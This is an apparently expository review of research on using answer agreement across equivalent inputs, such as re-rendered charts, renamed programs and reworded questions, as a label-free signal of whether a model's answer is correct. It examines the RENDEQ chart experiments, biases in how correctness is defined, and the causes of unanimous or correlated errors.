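*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set, shows how much manual work it can take to make inputs equivalent. Fu, Guo and colleagues discarded graphs of functions that didn't clearly show the property being asked about. For science diagrams, one of them wrote the text versions by hand, because GPT-4's descriptions tended to include reasoning that made the questions easier. On average, the models of the time did 15 to 29 percentage points worse with images than with text.

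The inputs in one of their pairings aren't fully equivalent, because a list of chess moves determines the final position but can't be recovered from it. GPT-4 Turbo named the winner of a game correctly 85.7 per cent of the time from the moves, but only 50.4 per cent from the written position. The extra information in the moves may explain some of that gap.

*Compose and Fuse* (2025) found that adding the image to the text on Fu and colleagues' problems gave little or no improvement. Tang and colleagues found an exception in GPT-5, which answered 99.9 per cent of the network questions correctly when it had both equivalent forms.

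Notation tests use representations that chemists, musicians and chess players work with. But they are limited to the few fields that have two exact notations, so they provide little evidence about everyday questions.

### Renamed variables and edited programs

Consistently renaming the variables in a formula or program doesn't change its meaning, as long as no new name clashes with an existing one. "If x > 0, then x + y > 0" makes the same claim about whole numbers from zero upwards as "if b > 0, then b + a > 0". Some larger edits to a program, such as turning one kind of loop into another or swapping two steps that don't affect each other, also preserve its behaviour, so the answer to "What does this program print?" stays the same.

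The guarantee comes from the rules of the programming language, so it is stronger than a test on sample inputs, like the one Valentin and colleagues used. Such a test can reveal a difference but can't prove that there is none. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so a generator has to start from one program and apply edits already known to preserve its behavior.

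Renaming can also remove helpful information. A program runs the same whether a variable is called "total_price" or "v7", but a reader can infer what the number is for only from the first name. A model that fails after the renaming may have relied on the name instead of working through the code. Code full of arbitrary names is also unlike the code people usually write, so more drastic edits make the test less realistic.

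### When a proof of equivalence proves too much

For mathematics written in a formal language, a computer can check a proof that two statements are equivalent. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because ordinary logical equivalence means only that each statement implies the other. Any two proven theorems meet this condition, since each is true regardless of the other. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem.

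Agreement can also mislead when different questions share a correct answer. "Is it true that 1 + 1 = 2?" and "Is Fermat's Last Theorem true?" are both correctly answered "yes". A model that says yes to everything will answer both correctly, but its agreement isn't evidence that it knows either fact. The questions in a useful equivalence set must therefore have the same meaning as well as the same correct answer.

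Yu and colleagues tested BEq+, an existing program that looks for proofs in both directions. It accepted 94 to 96 per cent of pairs that were logically equivalent but unrelated. Their own method, which compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, accepted none of these pairs. But it can be stricter than a reader would be. For instance, it doesn't match a < b with a + 1 < b + 1, because the quantities on each side differ.

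*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the steps that can turn one statement into the other to ones such as logical rearrangement and rewriting with an equation from a standard mathematical library. Its search accepted none of 934 non-equivalent pairs and 65.6 per cent of 369 equivalent ones. BEq+ accepted 10 of the non-equivalent pairs and 61.8 per cent of the equivalent ones. Without such restrictions, stronger provers accept more non-equivalent pairs. Under two of four prompts, a language model proved that each statement implied the other for about two in five non-equivalent pairs.

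Both groups use equivalence to grade translations into a formal language, so their results don't show whether models answer equivalent statements alike. A test built this way would contain very few false rewrites but would exclude about a third of the genuine ones. It would also cover only formal statements, and the proof can't show that a formal statement matches the ordinary sentence it came from.

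### What the charts leave out

RENDEQ's charts are less realistic than published ones. The example puts a region (South), a quarter (Q4) and a site (Site D) on the same axis, where they don't belong together. This keeps a model from guessing the answer from general knowledge, which is an advantage. But readers of real charts also use titles, captions and expectations about the subject, which can help or mislead them.

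The generator can also draw charts from a public benchmark's tables and use styles outside its normal range. Khanbayov and Kurban ran neither test, so nobody knows whether their results carry over to real charts. Charts drawn from those tables would contain realistic data but would still lack the annotations, unusual layouts and scanning defects found in published charts.

Redrawing a published chart requires its data, which often isn't available. *Chartographer* (2026) rebuilds existing charts as code and checks that the question still works on the rebuilt version. It then changes the data instead of the style, so that the correct answer changes too. This catches models that ignore the image, which re-rendering can't do because such a model will give the same answer to all eight drawings. The same kind of reconstruction could supply real charts for re-rendering, but if it misread a value,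 the new drawings would be equivalent to one another and not to the original, and the answer key would contain the same mistake.

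## Did agreement track accuracy on re-rendered charts?

On RENDEQ's charts, when a model gave the same answer across all eight drawings, it was usually right. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open models from 2024 or early 2025: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and InternVL2 with 8 billion. Each model answered 1,050 questions, 350 from each of three generated datasets. It answered each question once per drawing, with random sampling off. Most questions had categorical answers, such as South, and the rest had numerical ones.

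They compared agreement with two other label-free scores. The first, *token probability*, is the average log-probability the model gives to the pieces of text in its answer. It takes only one run but requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas agreement requires only the answers. The second is agreement among eight resampled answers to a single drawing.

| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | InternVL2 8B |
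|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of agreement across drawings | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy on a single drawing | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over eight answers to one drawing | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy of a vote over eight drawings | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |

Agreement predicted correctness better than token probability did on the larger Qwen model and on InternVL2. On the smaller Qwen model, the two did not differ significantly (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: −0.030 to 0.011). Khanbayov and Kurban made about 18 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, which raises the risk of a chance finding. But the p-values for the two clear differences were below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after a correction.

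Agreement across drawings also tracked accuracy better than agreement across resampled answers on every model. The AUROC was higher by 0.093 for the larger Qwen model, 0.061 for the smaller one and 0.157 for InternVL2, and by 0.102 with all three pooled. In the text experiments, rewording did slightly worse than resampling, perhaps because some rewordings changed the meaning.

Voting over the model's answers to eight drawings of the same chart was 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points more accurate than using a single drawing. Voting over eight resampled answers to one drawing required the same number of answers but changed accuracy by only −0.8 to 1.3 points. Part of that difference could come from the random sampling that resampling requires, which can make each answer worse.

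Agreement and token probability make partly different mistakes, so Khanbayov and Kurban combined them with a logistic regression, which fits a weight for each score. They fitted it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been tested once. The combined score had a higher AUROC than token probability alone, by 0.103 for the larger Qwen model, 0.027 for the smaller one and 0.053 for InternVL2. The gain over the better single score for each model was only about 0.01 to 0.03. Fitting the regression requires questions with known answers, so the combined score is no longer label-free.

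### Two drawings can be worse than one

Khanbayov and Kurban repeated the analysis using only the first one, two or four drawings of each set.

| K | AUROC, Qwen 7B | AUROC, Qwen 3B | AUROC, InternVL2 | Vote accuracy, Qwen 7B | Vote accuracy, Qwen 3B | Vote accuracy, InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 64.4% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 62.2% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
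| 4 | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.846 | 68.2% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.905 | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |

The paper's table shows accuracy dipping by 2.2 to 2.8 points on every model at K = 2, although its text says that accuracy rises steadily with K and doesn't dip there. The paper's theory allows for a dip, because the median of two readings is their mean. For categorical answers, the first answer wins a tie, so a vote of two always gives the same result as the first drawing alone. The whole loss must therefore come from the numerical questions. These make up 30 per cent of the total, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 7 to 10 points. A system that can use only two drawings would do better to keep one of the readings than to average them.

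They also write that the results for K = 8 match their main results exactly. The accuracies match, but the AUROC values are lower than those in the first table, with the largest gap for the smaller Qwen model (0.824 compared with 0.858). If the lower figure is correct, agreement scores 0.043 below token probability on that model instead of tying with it.

Pairwise agreement, which doesn't overestimate at small K, averaged 0.09 to 0.11 lower than ordinary agreement. It ranked the questions almost as well, with an AUROC at most about 0.005 lower. The choice between them therefore matters for setting a threshold, but hardly at all for deciding which of two answers to trust more.

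### Accuracy at each level of agreement

The table shows how often the models were right at each level of agreement, with the number of questions in brackets. Khanbayov and Kurban published these results in ten bins, which closely match the possible counts out of eight.

| Agreement | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | InternVL2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/8 | 90.5% (430) | 86.1% (381) | 92.3% (284) |
| 7/8 | 81.0% (211) | 80.0% (175) | 85.6% (188) |
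| 6/8 | 57.8% (116) | 54.5% (134) | 68.1% (135) |
| 5/8 | 47.2% (108) | 37.5% (152) | 44.1% (152) |
| 4/8 | 1.1% (87) | 0.9% (107) | 1.8% (114) |
| Below 4/8 | 1.0% (98) | 0.0% (101) | 1.1% (177) |

When all eight answers matched, they were right 86 to 92 per cent of the time. A system that answered only in those cases would cover 41 per cent of the questions with the larger Qwen model, 36 per cent with the smaller one and 27 per cent with InternVL2. If it also answered when seven of the eight matched, coverage would rise to 61, 53 and 45 per cent respectively, and 13, 16 and 10 per cent of the answers it gave would be wrong.

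InternVL2 was the least accurate of the three models when given one drawing of a chart, and it was unanimous least often, but its unanimous answers were at least as reliable as those of the others. Likewise, with computer programs, matching answers were better evidence of correctness for a weak Llama model than for Claude 4 Opus. A model whose answers change easily when it can't work out the correct one has fewer errors among its unanimous sets.

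Agreement overstated the chance of being right at every level. At 6/8 agreement, for example, the models were right 55 to 68 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent. The expected calibration error of agreement was 0.146 for the larger Qwen model, 0.196 for the smaller one and 0.142 for InternVL2. Khanbayov and Kurban write that this was the lowest of any score on all three models, but their table gives resampling a lower 0.164 on the smaller Qwen model. They also write that token probability was clearly worse calibrated than agreement on every model, with no overlap between the confidence intervals, but the published intervals overlap on both Qwen models. They had to rescale token probability to run from 0 to 1 before calculating its calibration error, so the result also depends partly on the rescaling.

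### The definition of "correct" favours agreement

Khanbayov and Kurban count a question as correct if the model was right on more than half of the eight drawings. Wu and colleagues used almost the same definition in their text experiments. Both definitions strengthen the link between correctness and agreement in the same way.

A categorical question with agreement of one half or less can't count as correct, even if the vote is right. That is why accuracy in the table drops from about 40 per cent at 5/8 to about 1 per cent at 4/8. The few questions at 4/8 that do count as correct are probably numerical, because a reading can be within 5 per cent of the true value without being within 5 per cent of the median.

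Khanbayov and Kurban don't discuss how this affects their results, so the figures below are new calculations from their published counts. Agreement was one half or less on 49 per cent of the questions counted as wrong for the larger Qwen model, 46 per cent for the smaller one and 62 per cent for InternVL2. Agreement ranks these questions below nearly every correct one, largely because of the definition. Among the sets with agreement above one half, the AUROC is about 0.74 for each Qwen model and 0.77 for InternVL2, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 overall.

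Those lower figures understate how well agreement tracks accuracy, because many of the scattered sets did produce a wrong vote, which low agreement correctly flagged. A cleaner test would check whether the modal answer (or the median, for numbers) was right, since a system would return that answer. The published accuracies give a rough estimate of how many correct votes the definition counted as errors. For the larger Qwen model, the vote was right on 736 questions but only 680 counted as correct, a difference of about 56. The difference is about 58 for the smaller Qwen model and 69 for InternVL2.

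For categorical questions, agreement must have been one half or less in all of these votes. If the same holds for numerical questions, the AUROC for predicting a correct vote is between 0.78 and 0.80 for the larger Qwen model, between 0.76 and 0.79 for the smaller one, and between 0.80 and 0.85 for InternVL2. Agreement still predicts correctness well above chance, but clearly less well than the headline figures suggest. The accuracy of unanimous sets barely changes, because when all eight answers match, the vote is right whenever more than half of the answers are.

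The definition may also favour agreement over token probability. Agreement and the label "correct" both come from the same eight answers, so scattered answers lower agreement and make the label less likely, while token probability has no such link to the label. If a model gives the right answer on four drawings with high token probability, the question is still marked wrong and the high probability counts as a mistake.

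Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that AUROC comparisons become skewed when errors in the correctness label depend on the score under test. They compared eight confidence scores on four question-answering datasets, using seven ways of marking an answer right or wrong. Some of these count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the most common version tends to mark long answers as wrong. With such marking, answer length alone looked competitive as a confidence score. Length ranked last when language models marked the answers, a method that matched human judgement better.

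Label errors do less harm to a comparison when they are unrelated to the score. According to Santilli and colleagues, such errors favour no method, though they can pull every AUROC towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) likewise finds that purely random errors bias the estimate. The definition used for the charts produces the more harmful kind of error, because nearly all the correct votes it marks as wrong have low agreement.

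The published totals aren't enough to work out how token probability would compare under the cleaner definition, because token probability's AUROC would change too. The tie on the smaller Qwen model and the 0.033 lead on InternVL2 are the results most likely to change.

The tie also depends on the tolerance for numerical answers. On the smaller Qwen model, agreement was ahead at tolerances of 1 and 2 per cent, and token probability was ahead at 5 and 10 per cent. Khanbayov and Kurban report that token probability's AUROC was the same at every tolerance. This makes sense only if they varied the tolerance for deciding whether two answers match but kept the tolerance for deciding whether an answer is correct fixed, because changing which answers count as correct would normally change the AUROC of any score.

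### Within one type of chart, token probability does about as well

Khanbayov and Kurban also report the AUROC for each chart family, with the three models pooled and 450 results per family.

| Chart family | Agreement | Token probability | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic axis | 0.969 | 0.835 | agreement better |
| Bar | 0.942 | 0.881 | no |
| Line | 0.783 | 0.739 | no |
| Grouped bar | 0.800 | 0.840 | no |
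| Pie | 0.780 | 0.876 | no |
| Stacked bar | 0.829 | 0.909 | token probability better |
| Scatter | 0.804 | 0.903 | token probability better |

Token probability had the higher value in four of the seven families, and the difference was clear for scatter and stacked bar charts. Khanbayov and Kurban link those two results to errors that fall mostly on a single wrong answer, which agreement can't detect.

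Averaged over the seven chart families, agreement had an AUROC of 0.844 and token probability 0.855. With all charts mixed together, agreement averaged 0.876 over the three models and token probability 0.838. Agreement's overall lead must therefore come largely from comparing questions about different types of chart. The models gave at least two different answers on 87 per cent of grouped bar charts but 32 per cent of line charts, and across the seven families this share correlated with accuracy at −0.69. Agreement is thus partly a sign that a question belongs to a difficult family, which the user may already know from looking at the chart.

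The choice of score therefore depends on which charts a system reads. For a system that handles many kinds of chart, agreement had a real advantage on two of the three models. For a system that reads only scatter charts, token probability would be better and would take an eighth of the compute.

### Most answers rested on at least one misreading

In separate queries, Khanbayov and Kurban asked the model for the values that each answer depended on. It got at least one value wrong on about 80 per cent of questions. It read every value correctly but still answered wrongly on only 5 to 7 per cent.

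Even so, the final answer was right on 55 to 62 per cent of the questions with a misreading, probably because many questions don't require exact values. Errors therefore seem to come mainly from reading the chart rather than from the reasoning afterwards, but the misreadings may not have caused the wrong answers. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the three categories should cover every question, as they do for the larger Qwen model, but add up to only 98.8 per cent for the smaller one and 97.5 per cent for InternVL2.

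### The plotting library mattered most

To find out which style changes affected the answers, Khanbayov and Kurban paired drawings of the same chart. For each style factor, they compared pairs that differed in that factor with pairs that shared it. Pairs from different plotting libraries received different answers 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for pairs from the same library.

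Printing values on the bars made a difference of 0.043, and changing the direction of the bars made a difference of 0.019. For the other 11 factors, including the spacing of tick marks and the starting angle of a pie, the difference was below 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero. The result for bar direction may be due to chance, because its confidence interval starts at 0.001. If none of the 14 factors mattered and the tests were independent, there would be an even chance of at least one result this strong.

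The library and the value labels had the largest effects, and they are also among the least cosmetic factors. Changing only the colours and fonts, which is what restyling a chart usually suggests, had no measurable effect.

These differences show that the library matters most, but not how much of the disagreement it causes. Khanbayov and Kurban interpret them as limits on each factor's contribution to the total disagreement, based on their theorem that the total can't exceed the sum of the single-factor contributions. The differences can't be such limits, because all 14 add up to less than 0.25, while the total disagreement is at least 0.355, the rate for drawings that share a library. The theorem concerns drawings that differ in only one factor, whereas these pairs differed in many at once. If two drawings already receive different answers because of their layout, also changing the library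 can't make them disagree more. The differences therefore probably understate what each factor can do alone.

### A space in a folder name reversed the result

Khanbayov and Kurban's first run, on one dataset, favoured agreement across re-rendered charts, but when they repeated the experiment on three datasets, token probability did better on every model. Agreement also did worse than resampling, by 0.054.

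To find the cause of the reversal, they fixed an error in how ties were broken, ruled out a style setting and the compression of the models, and confirmed that the larger Qwen model was the same file as before. None of this explained it.

The cause was a small script that Plotly uses to save its charts as images. The script had to move to a folder whose path contained a space, but the path wasn't in quotation marks, so the computer split it into separate words and the command failed. The generator then drew the chart with Matplotlib and noted the substitution in the chart's record. This happened every time the generator tried to use Plotly, so none of the images came from Plotly. Nobody had set up a check on how often the substitution occurred.

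Khanbayov and Kurban noticed the error only when they tried to calculate the effect of the plotting library and found that the library never varied. They corrected the script, redrew all three datasets from the same random seeds and reran the models. Both libraries now appeared in 346 to 348 of the 350 sets in each dataset, and agreement was again ahead of token probability, by 0.040 with the three models pooled.

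Despite the fault, all eight drawings still showed the same data, and the answer key was still exact. But the fault removed much of the difference between the drawings, which the guarantee of equivalence doesn't cover. The repeated rewordings that Singh and colleagues found in their audit had the same effect in text. Running three datasets didn't help, because all of them went through the same faulty script.

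Anyone who measures agreement should therefore check the finished rewrites, not just the settings meant to produce them. For charts, they can count the images from each library and stop the run if any library is missing. This is easy with the published data because each image's record names its library, as *RENDEQ* describes. Looking at a few complete sets would also have revealed the problem.

Khanbayov and Kurban say they still lack an experiment with the library held fixed, which would show whether agreement works when only cosmetic details change. The faulty run comes close to this, since it used the same seeds and models but drew every chart in Matplotlib. In that run, agreement did worse than both token probability and resampling, so its advantage over them seems to depend on switching libraries. A vote over eight drawings beat a single drawing by roughly the same margin with and without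 the fault, so the benefit of voting did not depend on switching libraries.

### Comparisons still missing

Khanbayov and Kurban didn't test ordinary image changes, such as blurring or cropping. Resampling shows what happens when the image stays the same, but not whether exact re-rendering works better than a slight blur. This is perhaps the most important gap for practical use, because blurring, unlike redrawing, doesn't require the data behind the chart. Without that comparison, the experiments show that exact equivalence is useful for measuring the coupling, but not that it makes the coupling stronger.

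They also left out a standard label-free score, semantic entropy, which is the entropy of resampled answers grouped by meaning. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) partly fill this gap in a companion paper, *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, which tests the larger Qwen model on a related set of generated charts. Agreement across eight drawings had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.758 for semantic entropy and 0.705 for agreement among resampled answers. The first figure comes from 900 questions and the other two from only 300 of them, so the small lead over semantic entropy may not be real.

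The same model's agreement had reached 0.864 on the first set of charts. The drop may be due to differences in the new charts or to the definition of an error. The companion paper counts confident errors using the model's answer to one base drawing, not whether the model was right on more than half of the drawings.

No current model was tested, and newer models may be much less sensitive to the plotting library. In the chart comparisons that Ye scored, GPT-5.4 received 4.94 with Matplotlib and 4.97 with Plotly. But when a separate program first converted the charts into tables for GPT-5.4 to read, it received 4.08 with Matplotlib and 3.12 with Plotly. If switching libraries rarely changes a newer model's answers, most of its remaining errors may be wrong answers that it repeats on every version of a chart. Measuring this would take new runs on the same charts, probably with harder questions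 so that a more accurate model still makes enough errors to study.

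## When is a model unanimous and wrong?

When a model gave the same answer to all eight drawings of one of RENDEQ's charts, that answer was still wrong 8 to 14 per cent of the time. Out of 1,050 questions, the larger Qwen model made about 41 of these unanimous errors, the smaller one 53 and InternVL2 22. These errors account for 13 to 14 per cent of each Qwen model's wrong votes and about 6 per cent of InternVL2's. A user can't detect any of them from agreement and needs another check, chosen according to what caused the error.

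### One pattern, several causes

We can't tell what caused eight matching wrong answers from the answers alone. The simplest cause is a false statement that the model learned in training. Many people repeat that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model that learned this from their texts would give the same wrong answer however the question was worded. Showing that a model repeats an error is easier than finding the training text it came from.

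A model can misread something that every drawing of a chart shares, such as a point hidden behind another. The clearest sign of such a fault comes from scatter charts, where Khanbayov and Kurban report that the smaller Qwen model's most common answer was wrong on 150 questions, apparently every scatter question they asked it. The larger Qwen model was right on only 20 to 32 per cent of single scatter drawings, depending on the dataset. A single drawing style can't cause a failure this uniform. Hidden points could explain it, but so could a misunderstood question or a bug in the software that extracts the answers, and Khanbayov and Kurban don't separate these explanations.

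A model can also use a shortcut that gives the same wrong answer when the question is reworded. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" It would make that mistake if it compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, 14 and 2, although the researchers don't establish that it did.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can use a cruder shortcut and favour or avoid an option because of its position. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1-mini chose option D only about 16 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 per cent, regardless of which answer was in that position. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer from 50 to 29 per cent and that of GPT-4.1 from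 46 to 39 per cent, though with only 48 questions, part of these drops could be chance. The majority answer was the same in every order on only 35 per cent of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56 per cent for GPT-4.1.

A model's unanimous answer can be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Suppose a chart shows sales for two years and the question asks for "the value for March". If the key uses the later year and the model always reads the earlier one, its eight matching answers count as a unanimous error, although its reading of the question was reasonable. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that models consistently answered against the key. Of 46 questions that Ding put to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, all four missed six. On one of these, the key lists B and every model chose D. Either a wrong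 key or a misconception shared by all four models would produce that result, so someone who knows the subject has to check the question.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and a model unanimously gives the true answer to all 20. Those answers are marked as unanimous errors. If the model also makes 60 real unanimous errors, the key's mistakes account for a quarter of the total. For a better model that makes only 10 real unanimous errors, they account for two thirds. RENDEQ avoids most of this problem because its answer key is calculated.

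### How alike the wrong answers were on charts

A high concentration proves an answer right only if the model's wrong answers are spread widely enough, and the diffuseness L measures that spread. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated L for every categorical question on which the model's most common answer was wrong. They divided the total number of wrong answers by the number of times the model gave that answer. The median L was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2.

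These are low values. With eight answers, L = 1.33 means the model never gave the right answer and gave the same wrong answer six times. L = 1.50 means it gave one wrong answer four times, other wrong answers twice, and the right answer twice.

On 27 to 31 per cent of the questions, all the wrong answers were identical (L = 1). Not all of these were unanimous errors. If a model answers 45 five times and 40 three times, and 40 is correct, L is still 1, but agreement is only 5/8 and a cautious system would decline to answer.

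Khanbayov and Kurban found that most of the questions with L at or near 1 were about scatter and stacked bar charts. The evidence that scatter-chart errors are frequent is stronger than the evidence that they are unusually concentrated. Scatter charts accounted for 150 of the smaller Qwen model's 215 wrong modal answers, so they would make up most of almost any group of its errors. The median L for scatter charts was between 1.33 and 1.60 across the three models, no lower than for all charts together. For line, pie and logarithmic charts, each model had fewer than 25 wrong modal answers, too few for a precise estimate.

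### One threshold for every question

Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on generated charts and applying the threshold 1/L elsewhere. Their results allow a simple test of this proposal. The median values of L give thresholds of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.67. With eight drawings per set, at least seven answers must match to exceed 0.75, and at least six to exceed 0.67. The table combines these thresholds with the published accuracy at each level of agreement.

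| Model | Threshold from median L | Sets above it | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 641 | 87% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.75 | 556 | 84% |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.67 | 607 | 85% |

Clearing the threshold does not prove an answer right. The last column is below 100 per cent because between 81 and 92 sets per model cleared the threshold and were wrong. The test was also favourable, since the thresholds came from the same charts. The result could be worse on charts from another source, where the errors might be more concentrated.

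The proof of the threshold still holds, but it requires an L that is valid for the question being asked. Suppose the correct value is 40, and a model answers 45 seven times and 35 once. Eight wrong answers divided by seven gives L = 1.14, so the threshold for this question is 7/8. The agreement is also 7/8, and the rule correctly rejects the answer because agreement must exceed the threshold. The median threshold of 0.75 would accept it. A wrong modal answer can never exceed the threshold calculated from its own L, but it can exceed another question's threshold.

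The median L doesn't cover questions with a lower L, so a guarantee would have to use the lowest L that might occur. On these charts the lowest L is 1, so no set could pass.

Chance also causes some errors. A model with a true concentration of 0.6 will give at least seven matching answers out of eight about 11 per cent of the time, so some sets exceed 0.75 even though the model's concentration is lower.

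The median threshold works as a filter. Votes were right 84 to 87 per cent of the time for the sets above it, compared with 62 to 70 per cent for all the questions. But any other cut-off would also have some error rate, which can't be determined from L.

### Errors that repeated sampling can't expose

Methods that look for varied answers in text also miss errors that a model repeats consistently. The best-known of these methods is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.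 Semantic entropy can detect this because the answers differ. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data was wrong, because it is pursuing a reward or because its reasoning fails systematically.

The share of errors that agreement misses depends on the questions. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) collected five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were school arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions about format. All five answers matched in 421 of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, and 40 of those unanimous answers (9.5 per cent) were wrong. In the other 99 combinations, the majority answer was wrong 61 times. Agreement was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but 40 of the 101 errors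 were unanimous and could not have been detected by measuring scatter.

Arana and colleagues attribute the 40 errors to systematic misconceptions, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. For the prompts about format, they recorded only whether each output followed the instruction. Five outputs that broke the instruction in different ways therefore counted as matching answers, even though the model hadn't repeated the same mistake.

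On harder questions the share is much larger. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question with random sampling. The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond, where high agreement means at least 0.8.

| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with high agreement | Of these, wrong |
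|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models but no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A system that accepted GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would have been wrong almost half the time. Someone choosing between the two by agreement would have wrongly picked GPT-4.1.

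The same errors often recurred across participants. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got answers that showed high agreement, but at most 30 per cent of them were correct. Only two or three participants ran each question on average, so "every" is weaker than it sounds. But they wrote their prompts separately, so the errors persisted through at least some changes in the instructions. The question stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the errors would persist if it were reworded.

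Because the participants hadn't recorded which model versions they used, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did (0.89 compared with 0.82), but both models were right 48 per cent of the time. The results were similar in a smaller test of newer models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each. High-agreement answers were wrong 43 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

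Four-option questions are a hard case for agreement because they have only three wrong answers, so L can't exceed 3. Ding also used problems from the AIME mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and wrong answers to these were often scattered. In all six comparisons, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME than on GPQA, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 compared with 0.20 to 0.38. Studies that use only multiple-choice questions, such as the statistics questions on which Wu and colleagues found a cluster of consistent errors, may therefore underestimate how well agreement predicts correctness on open-answer questions.

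### Confidently wrong about something the model can answer

A model can repeat a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty in a different context. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions.

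They first kept only the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with random sampling off and five times with it on. Then they put a short text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test that they only need to pass. When the model then gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways, one of which was semantic entropy. They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

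Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were classed as certain. Models with additional training to follow instructions were worse. About 20 per cent of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Ding didn't test the cause of GPT-4.1's high agreement, but suspects that this kind of training also explains it, because the training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct.

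Simhi and colleagues compared the two contexts to check whether the errors the model made with certainty were just noise. For Mistral on one of the collections, 28 per cent of the questions with such an error in either context had one in both, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen errors, so the errors are partly systematic. The other 72 per cent had a certain error in only one context, and the study used only questions that the model answered correctly when they were asked alone. Resampling inside the misleading context could easily miss these errors, while a varied set of rewrites has a good chance of exposing them.

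They deliberately left out the opposite case, in which the model is certain of a wrong answer and lacks the right one. *HACK* (2025), a paper from the same year, covers both cases by sorting made-up answers on two scales, knowledge and certainty. The omitted case is more dangerous for someone who relies on agreement, because no change of context will bring out an answer that the model doesn't have.

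### A second model often makes the same mistake

Asking another model helps if the two models make different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on data from a public leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, and 60 per cent of the time on data from another leaderboard, HELM. Both figures are at least about double the study's baselines. Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. One pair of related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which is a problem because people would most want to pair the strongest models.

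Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent, so their matching answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. They are then both right on 72 per cent of questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2 per cent, so their matching answers are wrong 9 per cent of the time. That is still lower than the 20 per cent error rate of either model alone, but well above the 2 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

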